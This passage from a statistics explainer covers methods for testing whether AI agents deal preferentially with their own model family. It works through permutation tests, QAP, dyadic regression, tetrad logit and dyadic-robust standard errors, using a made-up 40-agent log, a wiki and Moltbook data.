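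Shuffling within time slots or tasks accounts for unequal opportunities to interact. Jochmans describes the general set-up as a set of urns, with random assignment only inside each urn. In one of his examples, a college grouped new students by their answers to a survey about matters such as smoking, then randomly assigned roommates within each group. In interaction logs, an urn could hold all the agents running in the same hour or working on the same question.

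In one version of the made-up log, ten A agents ran only in the morning, ten B agents ran only in the evening and the rest ran all day. Scattering the 194 deals at random over the 680 pairs whose hours overlapped gives an average of 108 same-family deals. A count of 114 or more now occurs about one time in five, compared with one in a thousand before. Shuffling labels within each shift is stricter still. The morning agents are all from A and the evening agents are all from B, so only the labels of the 20 all-day agents can change. When family and schedule are this closely linked, the log contains little information about the effect of family alone.

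The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) compares two properties of pairs. One 40-by-40 matrix might record which pairs of agents made a deal, and another which pairs share a family. The procedure shuffles the agents in one matrix, reordering its rows and columns in the same way so that each agent's 39 entries move together, and then measures how well the two matrices match. Shuffling the 780 pairs individually would scatter a busy agent's deals across the matrix and usually make the null distribution too narrow. Murtuza traces the idea to Mantel's 1967 paper on disease clusters and credits Krackhardt with formalising the procedure for social networks in the late 1980s.

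If the second matrix only records whether two agents share a family, QAP is equivalent to shuffling family labels. It is more useful for traits that belong to pairs rather than to single agents, such as the hours two agents overlapped or how similar their instructions were. With several such traits, a plain shuffle destroys the relationships among them, so analysts often shuffle only the part of one trait that the others do not predict.

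### A permutation test on the wiki

Murtuza's co-editing test counts how often two edits close together on a page come from different agents. At first, the program mistakenly discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before shuffling. That step is sensible when drawing a network of contacts between agents, but it makes a permutation test circular, because only pairs from different agents are left to count.

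The program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents, 2,286,667 in all. It then shuffled the agents' names among the edits, which gave some pairs the same name twice, so the shuffled counts of cross-agent pairs fell below the observed count. Practically any log would have produced the resulting p-value of about 0.0005, though it looked like strong evidence of coordination. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly equaled the total number of pairs.

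The corrected program selects pairs by page and time, ignoring agent names, and only then counts the cross-agent pairs. It does this in the same way for the real data and for every shuffle. This version produced the cross-agent share of 88.55% (24,052 of 27,162 pairs), which is lower than shuffling would produce. The share was still lower than shuffling would produce when Murtuza changed the minimum number of edits an agent needed to be included. It was 94.37% with all agents in the data and 78.70% with only those who had made at least ten edits. Murtuza thinks the share falls as the minimum rises because prolific agents return to their own pages more.

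The number of shuffles limits how small the p-values can be. Analysts usually count the real log as one of the possible arrangements, so 2,000 shuffles cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. A two-sided test doubles this limit to about 0.001. The circular test reached the first limit, and the corrected test reached the second at every activity threshold. These p-values show only that no shuffle was as extreme as the real data. The counts give a better idea of the size of the effect. Of the 27,162 pairs, 3,110 had the same author, compared with about 40 expected by chance if the 606 agents in the main analysis had all made the same number of edits.

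#### Busy pages

Murtuza left out eight general-purpose pages, such as the front page and a test page. Including them raises the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share to 95.17%. These eight pages would supply about 95% of the pairs in a test covering 2,655 pages, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. Ten edits to a page in one day form 45 pairs, and 100 edits form 4,950. The page that Murtuza identifies as the probable front page had 2,327 edits by 342 agents. Most visitors pass through such a page whatever they came for, so two edits on the same day may show only that two agents were on the wiki.

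Removing the front page would discard the agents' repeated defacements of it and some of their most widely quoted messages. One could instead calculate the cross-agent share for each page and then average over pages, so that the front page counts no more than any other.

#### Keeping editing sessions intact

The corrected test is still a poor measure of coordination between agents. Suppose agent A01 builds a list of links on a page, saving it five times between 10:00 and 10:20, and B01 reads the list and adds to it with three saves at 11:00. The eight edits form 28 pairs, of which 15 are cross-agent. If a program shuffles names from the whole wiki among these edits, nearly all 28 pairs become cross-agent. The page therefore looks less coordinated than expected by chance, even though B01 continued A01's work.

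Shuffling names edit by edit breaks up the runs of consecutive edits that agents make when they work in sessions. The real wiki differs from the shuffled one mainly because it has these runs, so the test detects a difference whether or not the agents also coordinate.

Murtuza says a full QAP would better preserve the structure of the data and suggests it for future work. But QAP could not test the cross-agent share. Giving all of one agent's edits to another agent keeps sessions intact, but two edits by different agents are still by different agents, so the share never changes. QAP could instead test, for example, whether agents with the same question share pages more often than agents with different questions.

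A better null model for the wiki would shuffle whole sessions:

1. Combine an agent's edits to the same page into one session if the gaps between them are shorter than, say, 30 minutes.
2. Record a meeting when two agents have sessions on the same page within 24 hours, and count the pairs of agents that meet on at least two different pages.
3. Swap agents' names between sessions that began in the same hour, moving each session as a block, and repeat the count.

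The swaps preserve session lengths, the popularity of each page and the number of sessions each agent had in each hour, but change which agents meet repeatedly. In the example above, A01 and B01 would count as having met once, not as 15 cross-agent pairs, and would contribute to the statistic only if they met again elsewhere. The total number of meetings would not work as the statistic, because the swaps leave the number of sessions on each page unchanged and so barely alter that total.

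An excess of repeat meetings may arise because agents with the same question look for the same pages. If the analyst can recover the questions from the posts, the swaps should therefore stay within groups of agents that had the same question. The choice of 30 minutes is arbitrary, and the result should not depend on it. Before trusting a null finding, an analyst could add artificial relays to a copy of the log and see how often the test detects them. If the test finds an excess, identifying the responsible pairs is a separate problem, because testing thousands of pairs at once produces many false alarms.

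### Mixing by number of links on Moltbook

Studies of Moltbook also report assortativity, but for a different trait, the number of links an agent has. Degree assortativity is the correlation between the link counts of the two agents joined by each link. It is positive if agents with many links tend to link with each other. Holtz found −0.210 in his reply network, so agents with many links tended to link with agents that had few. He interprets this as a hub-and-spoke pattern, closer to broadcasting than to conversation among equals.

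Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, also found a negative value in a larger network of 17,417 accounts from 2 February. They compared it with randomly rewired networks in which every account kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The real network's value was more negative, so unequal activity does not explain the whole pattern. Human networks tend to have positive values. *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks* lists positive values for all of its social networks and negative ones for its technological and biological networks.

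Degree assortativity on Moltbook does not show that agents avoid agents like themselves. An agent's number of links results from its interactions, rather than being a trait it had beforehand, and may be unrelated to its model family. Suppose families A and B have 20 agents each. In each family, one hub replies to the other 19 members, and nobody else replies to anyone. Every link is within a family, so r for family is 1. Every link also joins a hub to an agent with a single link, so degree assortativity is −1.

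Automatic posting could produce much of the Moltbook pattern. In Holtz's data, agents replied to 11.7 others on average but the median agent replied to only one, so a small number of agents did most of the replying. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) uses later data on 39,924 accounts. Half had written at most one comment, while one had written more than 120,000. An account that comments on almost everything will mostly reach quiet accounts, because most accounts are quiet. Its operator may have set it to answer every new post.

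Simulations can measure the two kinds of mixing separately. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had four language models from 2024 and 2025 build networks one member at a time. In the main runs, each newcomer was shown 50 randomly chosen members and picked three to link with. When the models were shown only how many links each member had, they tended to choose the most connected. When they were also shown a trait such as age or political orientation, they formed more links between members who shared it, and the effect was strongest for politics and religion. Differences in opportunity cannot explain this, because the members shown to each newcomer were chosen at random. But the traits were human ones written into the models' instructions, so the experiment does not show whether agents prefer their own model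 family. To test that on Moltbook, an analyst would need to know which model ran each account and which posts it had seen before it replied.

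## Dyadic regression over all pairs

Dyadic regression treats every pair as an observation and relates the outcome to several traits of the pair at once, whereas a permutation test compares the log with one null model at a time. An analyst can use the regression to check whether same-family pairs make more deals than mixed pairs with equal opportunities and equally active members. Graham (2019), in *Network Data*, traces the method to at least 1962, when the economist Jan Tinbergen modelled trade between two countries using traits such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. The method is also common in political science. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, counted 62 papers with analyses of pairs in three journals over five years.

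### The model

For an undirected link such as a deal, a typical model is

Yᵢⱼ = α + β·Sameᵢⱼ + γ·|xᵢ − xⱼ| + δ·(xᵢ + xⱼ) + aᵢ + aⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- Yᵢⱼ is the outcome for agents i and j, here 1 if they made a deal and 0 if not.
- α is a constant, the expected outcome for a mixed pair when all the other terms are zero.
- Sameᵢⱼ is 1 for a same-family pair and 0 for a mixed pair, so β is the family gap that remains after the other terms have done their work.
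- xᵢ is a measured trait of agent i, such as its budget. A negative γ means that agents with similar budgets deal more with each other, and a positive δ means that agents with large budgets deal more with everyone.
- aᵢ and aⱼ are agent effects, which absorb how active or attractive each agent is towards everyone.
- εᵢⱼ is the error, meaning whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

A deal between A01 and B01 is also a deal between B01 and A01, so each term in the regression must stay the same when the two agents are swapped. Sums and absolute differences of the agents' characteristics do. If the regression includes only the constant and the same-family term, α is the deal rate for mixed-family pairs, and β is the deal rate for same-family pairs minus α.

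The trait terms matter most when a trait is tied to the model family. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 25 agents, five on each of five models, hired one another to do tasks. Each agent had one of five skills. If each model had one agent per skill, as the design suggests, none of the 50 same-model pairs shared a skill at the start, while 50 of the 250 mixed pairs did. Agents that prefer to hire for skills they lack would then trade more within their own model, even if they had no preference between models. *Diagon* reports the share of trade between models rather than a regression over pairs. A regression would need a "same skill" column to account for this.

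Messages, offers and hires have a direction. The table then has two rows per pair, or 1,560 for the made-up log, and the model becomes

Yᵢⱼ = α + β·Sameᵢⱼ + γ₁xᵢ + γ₂xⱼ + γ₃|xᵢ − xⱼ| + sᵢ + rⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Each agent now has a sender effect s and a receiver effect r. *An optimal test for strategic interaction in social and economic network formation* (2020) describes agents with high sender effects as "extroverts" and those with high receiver effects as "popular". In Diagon, some model families drifted towards posting tasks and others towards doing them. If A agents mostly posted tasks and B agents mostly did them, most trades would be mixed even if no agent preferred the other family. The sender and receiver effects would account for this.

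β can be useful even if the true relationship is not linear. Aronow and colleagues define the coefficients as those of the best linear approximation in the population from which the agents came. Under this definition, β describes who deals with whom, and interpreting it as the effect of sharing a family requires a further argument.

### Yes/no, count and price outcomes

For a yes/no outcome, the linear model's coefficients are easy to read because they are differences in probability. However, its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, especially with many agent effects. Logistic regression, or logit, avoids this by using the same right-hand side to model the logarithm of the odds. In the made-up log, the logit coefficient on "same family" is 0.54, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 1.71.

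For counts, such as the number of messages between two agents, analysts often use Poisson regression, which sets the logarithm of the expected count equal to the right-hand side. A coefficient of 0.41 on "same family" would mean about 1.5 times as many messages. *Dyadic Regression* (Graham, 2019) fits this model to exports among 136 countries, or 18,360 directed pairs. Exports are about 0.90% higher when the exporter's economy is 1% larger, and about 0.89% higher when the importer's is. The data do not have to follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the formula for the expected amount is right. Poisson regression also keeps pairs with a count of zero. Taking logarithms of the counts themselves would drop these pairs, which make up 586 of the 780 pairs in the made-up log.

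Prices are harder to analyze, because a pair that made no deal has no price. A price regression on the made-up log would include only the 194 pairs that agreed, and same-family and mixed pairs may have made different kinds of deals. Suppose same-family agents trust each other's descriptions and so also trade cheap second-hand goods that mixed pairs would turn down. The average price would then be lower in same-family deals even if nobody gave a discount. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which covers a competition between negotiating agents, reports its regressions both for all negotiations and for only those that ended in a deal.

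All three kinds of outcome appear in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku. An item offered by Opus was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, though the p-value was 0.057. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Anthropic notes that because deals were not randomly assigned, the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

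None of these regressions tests for matching, because their rows are people, items or completed sales. A test would need a row for each possible seller-buyer pair, 4,692 in each mixed market, and a column showing whether the two agents ran on the same model.

### Overlap in time and place

Suppose the made-up log also records whether two agents were ever active in the same product category at the same time. Agents can leave offers open, so pairs without such an overlap can still make deals, but they rarely do:

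| | Same-family pairs with a deal | Mixed pairs with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 95 of 190 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No overlap | 19 of 190 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| All pairs | 114 of 380 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

With an overlap column added, the regression gives

Deal = 0.10 + 0.00·Same + 0.40·Overlap

When the regression includes overlap, the family gap falls from ten percentage points to zero, and the coefficient on overlap is 0.40. Half of the same-family pairs overlapped, compared with a quarter of the mixed pairs. Multiplying this 25-point difference by 0.40 gives the original ten-point gap.

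If the agents' operators assigned the categories and hours before launch, it is right to conclude that the agents had no preference for their own family. But if A agents went to categories where they had seen other A agents, their preference led to deals through overlap. Controlling for overlap then hides that preference, just as restricting the table to agents that shared a wiki page can. Both histories produce the same 780 rows, so no regression on those rows can determine which one occurred.

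As with the opportunity set, the analyst can fix this by using only what the operators set before the agents could act, replacing the observed overlap with the overlap that the launch times and assigned categories would have produced. Suppose the operators' schedules put a quarter of each group in the same place at the same time (95 of the 380 same-family pairs and 100 of the 400 mixed pairs). Scheduled overlap is then unrelated to family, and controlling for it leaves the gap at ten points. The other 95 overlaps among same-family pairs came from the agents' own movements. If the schedules had instead produced all the overlaps in the table, controlling for scheduled overlap would reduce the gap to zero, and opportunity would explain it.

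Alvarez and colleagues describe a similar requirement in an earlier model of friendship that allowed for both preferences and opportunities. Researchers using that model had to know the pattern of opportunities in advance or assume that it depended on different traits from the preferences. They seldom know this pattern for people, but an operator's launch file may show it for AI agents.

Prices in Project Deal show how much the timing of a control matters. Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item. They had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews, and after Anthropic controlled for this, the $6 difference shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Sellers named their asking prices before the agents started trading, so the agents' bargaining could not have affected them. In contrast, the agents chose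 the prices they listed in the market as part of their bargaining. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60 and sold it for $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby for $40 and sold it for $35. Controlling for the listed price would therefore remove much of Opus's advantage.

Controlling for a consequence of shared family, such as overlap, can also create a gap where there was none. If same-family agents meet routinely but mixed pairs meet only when both agents are unusually likely to trade, then among pairs that overlap, the mixed pairs will be more likely to trade. A regression that controls for overlap could then give a negative family coefficient even though no agent avoids its own family.

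The same problem can affect the trait the analyst is testing. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measures homophily on Chirper, a social network for AI agents, by turning each agent's posts into an average vector and comparing agents' vectors. Agents that follow each other may come to write alike because they read each other's posts. An analyst could avoid this by measuring similarity from posts written before two agents had any contact, or by using traits fixed at launch.

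Even the launch schedule is the wrong control when an operator launches its agents together so that they will trade with one another, because the schedule is then part of the suspected conduct. An analyst investigating operators should therefore report the gap with and without controlling for the schedule, and look into who set the schedule and why.

### Agent effects

Busy agents make deals with everyone, which can look like a preference for their own family. In the earlier example, each A agent doubles a pair's deal rate, so the rate is 10% for two B agents, 20% for a mixed pair, and 40% for two A agents. With 30 A agents and 10 B agents, a regression without agent effects gives a same-family gap of about 17 percentage points.

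Agent effects remove this gap only if the model combines them the way activity combines. In this example, activity multiplies the deal rate. A Poisson regression also multiplies agent effects, so its family coefficient is zero. A linear regression adds them and leaves a gap of five points, while a logit leaves an odds ratio of about 1.09. A small family coefficient that appears in one kind of model but not another is therefore weak evidence of a preference.

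With agent effects included, the regression can no longer estimate a coefficient for any trait of a single agent. An agent's budget, total running time and family are the same in all 39 of its rows, so its agent effect absorbs them. This removes the sum xᵢ + xⱼ from the undirected model and the separate terms for xᵢ and xⱼ from the directed one. In Graham's trade example, exporter and importer effects would absorb the sizes of the economies but not the distance between two countries. For AI agents, the regression can still estimate coefficients for traits of the pair, such as whether the two agents share a family or an operator, whether their schedules overlap, and how far apart their budgets are.

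With two families, the regression can estimate only the average of their preferences for their own family. The agent effects make a preference held only by A agents indistinguishable from a weaker preference in both families combined with a difference in activity. This is another reason to report the A–A, B–B and mixed rates separately.

Project Deal could estimate the effect of an agent's model even with a separate effect for each person, because many people had Opus in one market and Haiku in another. An ordinary log lacks this variation because each agent keeps one model throughout.

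An analyst could still estimate these coefficients by leaving out the agent effects and assuming that unmeasured activity is unrelated to the measured traits. Graham gives an example where this assumption may fail: members of the World Trade Organization may have tended to trade more even without joining. Similarly, a newer model family may be both more active and more common among agents with large budgets.

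### Comparing four agents at a time

Adding 40 agent effects to a logit biases the family coefficient, because each effect is estimated from only 39 rows and the errors in these estimates carry over to the coefficient. The effect of an agent with no deals has no finite estimate. Graham (2017), in *An Econometric Model of Network Formation with Degree Heterogeneity*, proposed tetrad logit, which avoids estimating the effects by comparing links among four agents so that the effects cancel.

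Take agents A03, A04, B03 and B04, and consider two arrangements of their deals:

1. A03 deals with A04 and B03 with B04, but A03 does not deal with B03, nor A04 with B04.
2. A03 deals with B03 and A04 with B04, but A03 does not deal with A04, nor B03 with B04.

Each agent has exactly one of these deals in each arrangement, so a busy agent makes both arrangements more likely by the same factor. The only systematic difference is that the first arrangement has two same-family deals and the second has none. Under the logit model, the first is therefore exp(2β) times as likely as the second, whatever the agent effects are.

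With the made-up deal rates of 30% and 20%, the first arrangement has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0576, and the second has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196. The ratio is 2.94, which is the square of the odds ratio, 1.71. If A03 is so active that its odds of a deal with anyone are three times as high, the probabilities rise to 0.0771 and 0.0263, but their ratio is still 2.94.

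The analyst repeats this for every set of four agents, discards the sets that show neither arrangement and chooses the β that best fits the rest. Only sets with two agents from each family help to estimate the family coefficient. The made-up log has 36,100 such sets, and each allows two comparisons, because A03 could also deal with B04 and A04 with B03. If all agents were equally active, an average of about 5,600 of the 72,200 comparisons would show one of the two arrangements, roughly 4,160 the first and 1,415 the second. Half the logarithm of the ratio of these two counts is 0.54, the same coefficient as before. The comparisons share agents and deals, so they contain far less information than 5,600 independent observations would.

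*Functional Differencing in Networks* (2023) explains why such comparisons work. In the logit model, the agents' link counts contain all the network's information about the agent effects. The information about β comes from comparing networks in which each agent has the same number of links but different partners, much as the fixed-activity null model does. Among four agents, such a comparison is possible only when their links form two separate pairs, a chain or a ring.

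Tetrad logit has practical drawbacks. Agents that dealt with nobody, or with everybody, contribute nothing to the estimate. The method also doesn't estimate the agent effects, so the analyst can't convert the odds ratio into a gap in percentage points or predict how likely a particular pair is to deal. The 3,103 labelled identities on the wiki form about 3.9 trillion sets of four, so an analyst would have to sample them.

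### When links depend on other links

All the models so far assume that a deal between two agents doesn't depend on deals elsewhere in the network. In Graham's version of the assumption, two agents gain the same from a link whether or not other links exist. Agents violate this assumption when they recommend partners to one another. If A01 deals with A02 and A03, both from its own family, and then introduces them to each other, the log may contain three same-family deals, only two of which A01 chose.

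Introductions through common partners can make agents' preference for their own family look stronger than it is. Suppose agents initially deal with 30% of their possible partners in their own family and 5% of those in the other, with each deal forming independently. About 83% of same-family pairs will then have a partner in common, compared with 44% of mixed pairs. If half of the pairs that have a common partner but no deal go on to make one, the family gap grows from 25 points to about 33, even though the agents' preference for their own family has not changed. Tetrad logit doesn't solve this, because it also treats links as independent after accounting for agent effects.

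The number of common partners is an imperfect control in the regression because it is partly a consequence of the family preference. Each deal also appears on both sides of the equation, as an outcome for its own pair and as part of the count of common partners for other pairs. With time-stamped data, an analyst can remove this circularity by relating the deals made in one week to the number of common partners each pair had at the end of the week before. Common partners may still reflect an unmeasured shared interest.

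Many closed triangles do not prove that agents introduce one another. Graham describes a network that links large American companies if they share a director. Two companies are much more likely to be linked if both are linked to a third, but one director who sits on three boards links all three companies to one another. Similarly, if we link every two agents that edited the same wiki page, a page with ten editors produces 45 links and 120 triangles. On Moltbook, Hou and Ji found that the network also divides into communities more sharply than their rewired versions of it, so activity alone does not explain the clustering, but shared topics might.

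Modelling the dependence directly is difficult. If three agents each find a deal worthwhile only when the other two deals also happen, they may end up with three deals or none, and their preferences do not determine which. Graham notes that models with such dependence usually allow many stable networks for the same preferences, and that the standard methods for handling this become impractical with many agents. Allowing for agent effects as well is harder still. *Tractable Identification of Strategic Network Formation Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) claims to be the first work in econometrics to show how to recover preferences when there are both agent effects and dependence between deals.

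Exponential random graph models treat the whole network as one observation. A simple version gives each possible network a probability proportional to

exp(θ₁·links + θ₂·same-family links + θ₃·triangles)

Here θ₂ is how much higher the log odds of a deal are for a same-family pair than for a mixed pair, when all other deals are fixed and the deal would complete the same number of triangles. Without the triangle term, the model is an ordinary logit over pairs. Including the term means that exact calculation requires a sum over every possible network, about 10²³⁵ for 40 agents, so analysts rely on simulation. Simple triangle terms often fit badly because each new deal makes others more likely, so the simulated networks end up almost empty or almost complete. Other terms work better, but choosing them takes judgement. *Forge* (2026), a language-model system that helps researchers specify these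 models, comes with a warning that its suggestions may contain errors.

Latent-space models give each agent a position in an imaginary space and make links more likely between agents that are close together. Two agents near a third are also near each other, so the model produces triangles even when no agent introduces two others. Because the model estimates positions from the links, if the A agents cluster in one region, it can attribute their deals either to family or to position. The family coefficient will then depend on how much freedom the analyst gives the positions.

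These assumptions are worth making when the analyst wants to study the dependence itself, for example because they suspect that agents recruit their partners' partners into a ring. An exponential random graph model suits a small log with nearly complete records. Several separate runs are preferable, because the analyst can then fit the model to one run and check whether it reproduces the triangles in another. A latent-space model is more useful for describing clusters or predicting missing links. The wiki's records are incomplete, and each missing link would distort the count of common partners for many other pairs. If the question is only whether same-family pairs make more deals than their schedules and activity would predict, the dyadic regression is easier to defend, as long as the analyst describes β as a pattern in the finished network, which may include the results of introductions.

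## Standard errors when pairs share an agent

Suppose A01's operator told it to accept almost any offer. All 39 of A01's pairs would become more likely to strike a deal. An analyst who treats the 780 pairs as independent would then count one instruction as 39 separate pieces of evidence. Aronow and colleagues give a similar example from politics, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country in the data.

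### The variance of an average

The average deal rate over all pairs is the simplest case. Suppose each outcome is the sum of an overall rate, one component for each agent and noise:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The agent components have variance σₐ², the noise has variance σε², and all are mutually independent. The variance of the average over N agents follows in four steps.

1. One outcome has variance 2σₐ² + σε².
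2. Two pairs with one agent in common have covariance σₐ². Two pairs with no common agent have covariance zero.
3. Each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs has an agent in common with 2(N − 2) other pairs, so the variance of the sum of all outcomes includes N(N − 1)(N − 2) of these covariances.
4. Dividing by the square of the number of pairs gives Var(Ȳ) = 4σₐ²/N + 2σε²/(N(N − 1)).

Suppose the agent variance in the made-up log is 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.12. One outcome then has variance 0.16, and the naive standard error is the square root of 0.16/780, or about 0.014. The correct standard error is the square root of 0.08/40 + 0.12/780, or about 0.046. The correlation between two pairs that share an agent is only 0.125, but the variance of the average includes 59,280 covariances between such pairs and only 780 variances. The 780 pairs therefore estimate the average deal rate about as precisely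 as 74 independent pairs would. Doubling the number of agents to 80 would about quadruple the number of pairs but only about halve the variance of the average.

Graham simulated 200 agents and calculated 95% confidence intervals that ignored shared agents. Depending on the coefficient, these intervals contained the true value only 52% to 79% of the time. Intervals that allowed for shared agents contained it 94% to 95% of the time. In his regression of exports among 136 countries, allowing for shared countries raised the standard error of the distance coefficient from 0.098 to 0.219.

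### The dyadic-robust formula

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the agent variance, and the dependence may not be a simple sum. The economists Fafchamps and Gubert proposed an estimator in 2007 that requires neither. For one regression coefficient, it is

V̂ = Σₙ Σₘ 1ₙₘ x̃ₙ x̃ₘ ûₙ ûₘ / (Σₙ x̃ₙ²)²

Here n and m each run over all pairs. The residual ûₙ is the outcome for pair n minus the regression's prediction, and x̃ₙ is the part of the explanatory variable that the other variables do not predict. The indicator 1ₙₘ is 1 if pairs n and m share at least one agent, and 0 otherwise. The dyadic-robust standard error is the square root of V̂.

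The formula keeps the product of the residuals for A01–A02 and A01–B07, because both pairs include A01, but drops the product for A01–A02 and B03–B04, which share no agent. Of the 608,400 possible products in the made-up log, it keeps 60,060: the 780 squares and the 59,280 products of different pairs with a common agent. Keeping all the products would be useless, because least squares makes their sum exactly zero.

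Aronow and colleagues proved that the estimator approaches the true variance as the number of agents grows, even if the regression only approximates the real relationship. They also showed how to compute it with ordinary software, by adding up 40 standard cluster-robust variances, one per agent, and subtracting the terms this sum counts more than once. In small samples V̂ can be negative. Cameron and Miller suggested in 2014 replacing negative values with zero or, when there are several coefficients, replacing the negative eigenvalues of the variance matrix with zero. A variance of zero can't support a confidence interval, so a negative value suggests that the log has too few agents for this method.

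Many researchers use two-way clustering instead, which groups the rows by the agent in the first column and again by the agent in the second. Cameron and Miller pointed out that this misses some of the dependence, as Tabord-Meehan (2017) reports in *Inference with Dyadic Data*. The rows A01–A02 and A02–A03 both involve A02, but two-way clustering treats them as unrelated because A02 is in the second column of one and the first column of the other. In a table that lists each pair once in alphabetical order, two-way clustering misses exactly a third of the products that should count, and the standard error of the average deal rate would be about 0.039 rather than 0.046. In a table with separate rows for each direction, it misses about half. Graham's trade example shows why the missed products matter. Exports from Japan to Korea may move with exports from Korea to Thailand, because the same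 conditions in Korea affect both its buying and its selling.

### The correction depends on the variable

Shared agents matter much less for the family gap. Each agent in the made-up log is in 19 of the 380 same-family pairs and 20 of the 400 mixed pairs, which is 5% of each. If A01 accepts almost any offer, it raises both deal rates by the same amount, so the gap does not change. Only the noise remains, and the correct standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The naive standard error is 2.9 points because it still includes the agent variance, which cancels out of the gap.

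The cancellation depends on agents being equally active towards both families. Suppose agents also differ in how strongly they prefer their own family, so that each agent adds its own amount to the deal rate in same-family pairs only. This amount does not cancel, because it affects only one side of the comparison. If it has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across agents, the correct standard error rises to 4.0 points. A confidence interval for the ten-point gap would then run from about 2 to 18 points.

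The cancellation also fails when the families differ in size. With 30 A agents and 10 B agents, each A agent is in 6% of the same-family pairs and 3.3% of the mixed pairs, while each B agent is in 1.9% of the same-family pairs and 10% of the mixed pairs. The problem is worse when comparing A–A pairs with B–B pairs, because each agent appears in only one of the two groups.

| Estimate | Naive standard error (points) | Correct standard error (points) |
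|---|---|---|
| Average deal rate | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Family gap, 20 A and 20 B | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Family gap, 20 A and 20 B, tastes differ | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Family gap, 30 A and 10 B | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| A–A rate minus B–B rate, 20 A and 20 B | 4.1 | 9.6 |

In the same regression, the naive standard error can therefore be slightly too large for one coefficient and less than half the correct size for another. In principle, the dyadic-robust formula adjusts for this automatically, because it multiplies the residuals by the explanatory variable. But the formula is least reliable for the balanced comparison, where it has to estimate a small variance from thousands of positive and negative products that nearly cancel.

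*Rate-Agnostic Wald Inference for Dyadic Regressions* (Harrison and Jacho-Chávez, 2026) identifies the problem in general terms. Its proofs do not cover a pair characteristic that sums to zero for every agent. The same-family variable in the balanced log has this property after its average is subtracted. If agents' tastes differ enough, the products stop cancelling and the usual theory applies again, but the analyst doesn't know in advance whether they do.

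### How many agents are enough

Tabord-Meehan worked out when an analyst can divide a coefficient by its dyadic-robust standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. Pairs that share no agent must be independent. It must also be true that either every agent is in a limited number of pairs, however large the log grows, or every agent is in a substantial fraction of all possible pairs. In the second case, the influences of shared agents must mostly reinforce one another rather than cancel out.

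He then simulated logs that met or broke these conditions and recorded how often a 95% interval contained the true value:

| Agents | All pairs present | Two agents in about half the pairs each could have | All pairs present, influences cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 93.6% | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| 250 | 94.3% | 89.4% | 84.0% |

The last column uses a design with two groups of nearly equal size, where an agent's shock raises outcomes within its group and lowers them between groups. The products in the formula then follow nearly the same pattern as in the balanced family comparison. Adding agents beyond 100 barely helps. Such situations are hard to avoid in tests of matching between two equal families, although Tabord-Meehan expected practitioners to regard them as pathological in most settings.

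The middle column shows a risk for logs with hubs, which are agents that appear in far more rows than the rest. A log may have hubs when the table leaves out pairs that had no chance to interact. Tabord-Meehan suggests replacing the usual 1.96 with the critical value of a t distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of agents multiplied by the median number of pairs per agent and divided by the largest number for any agent. Every agent in the made-up log is in 39 pairs, so the degrees of freedom equal the number of agents, 40, and the critical value is 2.02. A log of 6,000 agents in which the median agent is in 4 pairs and the busiest in 400 would have only 60 degrees of freedom. With 250 agents, the correction raised coverage in the hub design from 89.4% to 93.4%.

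Aronow and colleagues considered 50 to 100 agents enough in their simulations, which included every pair. Tabord-Meehan's rough guide is 150, with small-sample corrections. Standard errors from 40 agents still look unreliable in more recent simulations by Harrison and Jacho-Chávez, where nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 86% to 90% of the time and the dyadic-robust standard errors were on average 13% to 19% too small.

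The preprint also covers a jackknife, which leaves out one agent at a time, starting with A01 and all 39 of its rows, and re-estimates the coefficient each time. The spread of the 40 estimates gives a variance that can never be negative. With 40 units, the jackknife standard errors were between 9% and 39% too large. In large samples they are at worst still too large, so a test based on them does not reject too often. In the balanced family comparison without differing tastes, the jackknife standard error would be roughly 3.8 points instead of 2.5. The preprint is only weeks old, and AI agents helped to prove its results, though the authors say they take full responsibility for them.

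Agent effects remove the differences in general activity that inflate the standard error when there are 30 A agents and 10 B agents. But they also add a parameter for every agent, so the number of parameters grows with the number of agents, while Harrison and Jacho-Chávez assume it is fixed.

### Resampling agents instead of pairs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial samples from the data and recalculating the estimate each time. Drawing individual pairs would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, proposes a method that can be applied to pairs as follows:

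1. For each agent, calculate how far the average outcome of its pairs is from the overall average. For each pair, calculate what remains after accounting for both agents.
2. Draw 40 agents with replacement, and give each its deviation from step 1, shrunk by a factor estimated from the data.
3. For each pair of drawn agents, multiply the remainder by two random numbers, one per agent, with mean zero and variance one.
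4. Add the parts together, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.

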